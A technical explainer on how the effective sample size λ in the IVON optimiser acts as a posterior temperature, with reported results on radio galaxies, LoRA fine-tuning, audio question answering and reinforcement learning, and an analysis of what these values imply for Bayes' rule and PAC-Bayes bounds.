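Ray and colleagues also prove a result for weights that a rule chooses from the data. They assume that as n grows, η shrinks along a predictable path while λ = ηn still grows without limit. The posterior is then approximately Gaussian around ŵ, with a variance proportional to 1/λ. The posterior mean is as accurate as ŵ only if λ grows faster than √n. At λ = √n, the posterior mean differs from ŵ by about as much as the sampling error of ŵ.

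These guarantees describe the resulting posterior and don't provide a new way to choose η. They don't cover the choices of η that shrank like 1/n, because λ doesn't grow in those cases. The proofs also assume a fixed number of weights, so they don't cover networks that grow with the data.

### The effective sample size in IVON

IVON, the optimiser that Shen and colleagues introduced, trains a Gaussian q with a separate variance for each weight:

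$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\lambda\,(h + \delta)}.$$

Here h is a running estimate of the curvature of the average loss, δ is the weight decay and λ is the effective sample size. Setting λ to the number of training examples gives T = 1, and larger values give a cold posterior. The weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(λδ). Raising λ with δ unchanged therefore also narrows the prior, so the result is a cold posterior in the strict sense, not a tempered one.

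Mohan and Scaife (2025), in *Natural gradient descent for improving variational inference based classification of radio galaxies*, tried setting λ to 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 times the number of examples. A λ of 10 times the number of examples worked best, with a test error of 3.1%, compared with 3.4% at 100 times. The spread across ten runs was more than 1 percentage point, so these two settings are hard to separate by test error alone. Calibration error was also lower at 10 times, at 8.4 compared with 12.2 at 100 times.

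Work on language models uses much larger values of λ. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, applied IVON to LoRA, which freezes a pretrained model and trains only small matrices that it adds to the frozen weights. They used 5 × 10⁵ or 10⁶ for six commonsense reasoning datasets and 10⁷ for the GSM8k maths word problems. Chen (2026), in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, notes that people often set λ to the size of the training set, but used 10⁷ for about 8,100 multiple-choice questions. Chen advises using a much larger λ on very small datasets to keep training stable.

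| Task | Training examples n | λ | n/λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying radio galaxies | n | 10n | 0.1 |
| Audio questions | about 8,100 | 10⁷ | 0.0008 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8k) | about 7,500 | 10⁷ | 0.00075 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths problems | about 17,000 | 10⁹ or 10¹⁰ | 0.000017 or 0.0000017 |

The last column is the temperature only if the training loss is averaged over examples. Standard training code for language models averages over tokens, the word fragments that the model predicts. The log-likelihood of a written solution is a sum over its tokens, so with this average, Bayes' rule corresponds to setting λ to the number of training tokens. If the GSM8k solutions average 100 tokens, the temperature is 0.075, which is 100 times the value in the table. Each audio question has a one-letter answer, so their temperature stays near 0.0008.

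Even with a narrow q, Cong and colleagues raised average accuracy across the six commonsense datasets from 79.5% with a standard optimiser to 80.8%. Average calibration error fell from 18.7 to 13.3 when they used only the means of q, and to 10.1 when they averaged the predictions of ten draws. Much of the gain therefore came from the training method rather than from averaging over weights. Removing the 10% of trained parameters with the highest variance also contributed to the improvement in calibration.

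### Changing λ after training

Because λ appears in the formula for the variance, one can change it after training without changing the means. Cong and colleagues tested this with a three-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on general science questions. They evaluated it on college-level questions in five subjects, with these average results:

| λ at test time | Accuracy | Calibration error | Log loss |
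|---|---|---|---|
| same as in training | 41.8% | 12.0 | 1.27 |
| 2 times | 42.3% | 13.4 | 1.28 |
| 5 times | 42.9% | 12.1 | 1.28 |
| 10 times | 42.8% | 11.9 | 1.28 |
| infinite (means only) | 42.4% | 13.1 | 1.29 |

They recommend a moderately larger λ, but the log loss barely changes, and the largest gain, 1.1 points, is about the size of the standard errors for individual subjects (0.5 to 2.0 points). In Chen's experiments, a narrower q at test time raised accuracy slightly but worsened calibration. The paper calls the multiplier on λ a temperature, so a higher temperature there means a colder posterior.

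These tests don't measure how λ affects training. Multiplying λ at test time rescales the variances of a trained q, while a different λ during training could also move its means.

### λ as a noise level in reinforcement learning

Venkatkrishna and colleagues used IVON to make a language model's attempts at a problem more varied, by drawing several sets of weights from q. Their training method rewards correct answers and learns from the differences in reward among 16 attempts at the same problem, so it learns nothing if all 16 succeed or all fail.

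Their main method uses four draws, each producing four of the 16 attempts. On one of their two models, λ = 10⁹ gave an average score of 44.0% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.0% without IVON. At 10¹⁰ the score was 41.4%, and at 10⁸ training collapsed and the score was zero. A variant that computes a separate update from each draw and averages the updates did best at 10¹⁰, with 43.6%. The best λ therefore depends on how the algorithm uses the draws, even with the same model and data. They call 10⁹ a good default but say λ needs tuning for each model.

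The variance formula shows why λ = n would not work here. At the starting curvature of 0.001, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.001 when λ = 10⁹ and 0.003 when λ = 10⁸, and training collapsed at λ = 10⁸. Setting λ to 17,000, the number of training problems, would raise the standard deviation to 0.24. In the large-sample theorem, by contrast, changing η by a factor of ten hardly matters.

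### What these values mean for Bayes' rule and PAC-Bayes

At λ = 10⁷, each audio question counts about 1,200 times in the posterior. Suppose one setting of the weights gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 0.66 and another gives it 0.60. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the first setting by 1.1, but at this λ the factor is about 10⁵¹. One question doesn't justify that large a change. The spread of q therefore doesn't measure how uncertain a Bayesian would be about the weights, although it can still improve calibration.

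In reinforcement learning, where no value of λ corresponds to Bayes' rule, q is a distribution of useful perturbations, and λ sets their size.

A PAC-Bayes bound allows any λ fixed in advance, but it gives no useful guarantee at these values. For an error rate on the audio questions, the moment term λ/(8n) is about 154 at λ = 10⁷. A smaller λ for the certificate would reduce this term, but the KL penalty would still be a problem because Chen set the weight decay to zero, which corresponds to a flat prior over all possible weights. A flat prior is not a probability distribution, so the theorem doesn't apply.

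Venkatkrishna and colleagues used a weight decay of 10⁻⁸, which at λ = 10⁹ gives a prior variance of 0.1. Narrowing one weight's variance from 0.1 to 10⁻⁶ adds about 5.3 nats to the KL penalty, so narrowing seven billion weights adds about 37 billion nats, before counting the distance of the means from zero. With 17,000 problems, a square-root bound is non-vacuous only if the KL penalty is below 34,000 nats.

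A test-set bound gives a much tighter guarantee for models like these because it has no KL penalty. The audio model got about 19% of roughly 2,400 held-out questions wrong. If the model and all its settings, including λ, had been chosen without using those questions, the bound would put its true error rate below about 22%, with δ = 0.05.
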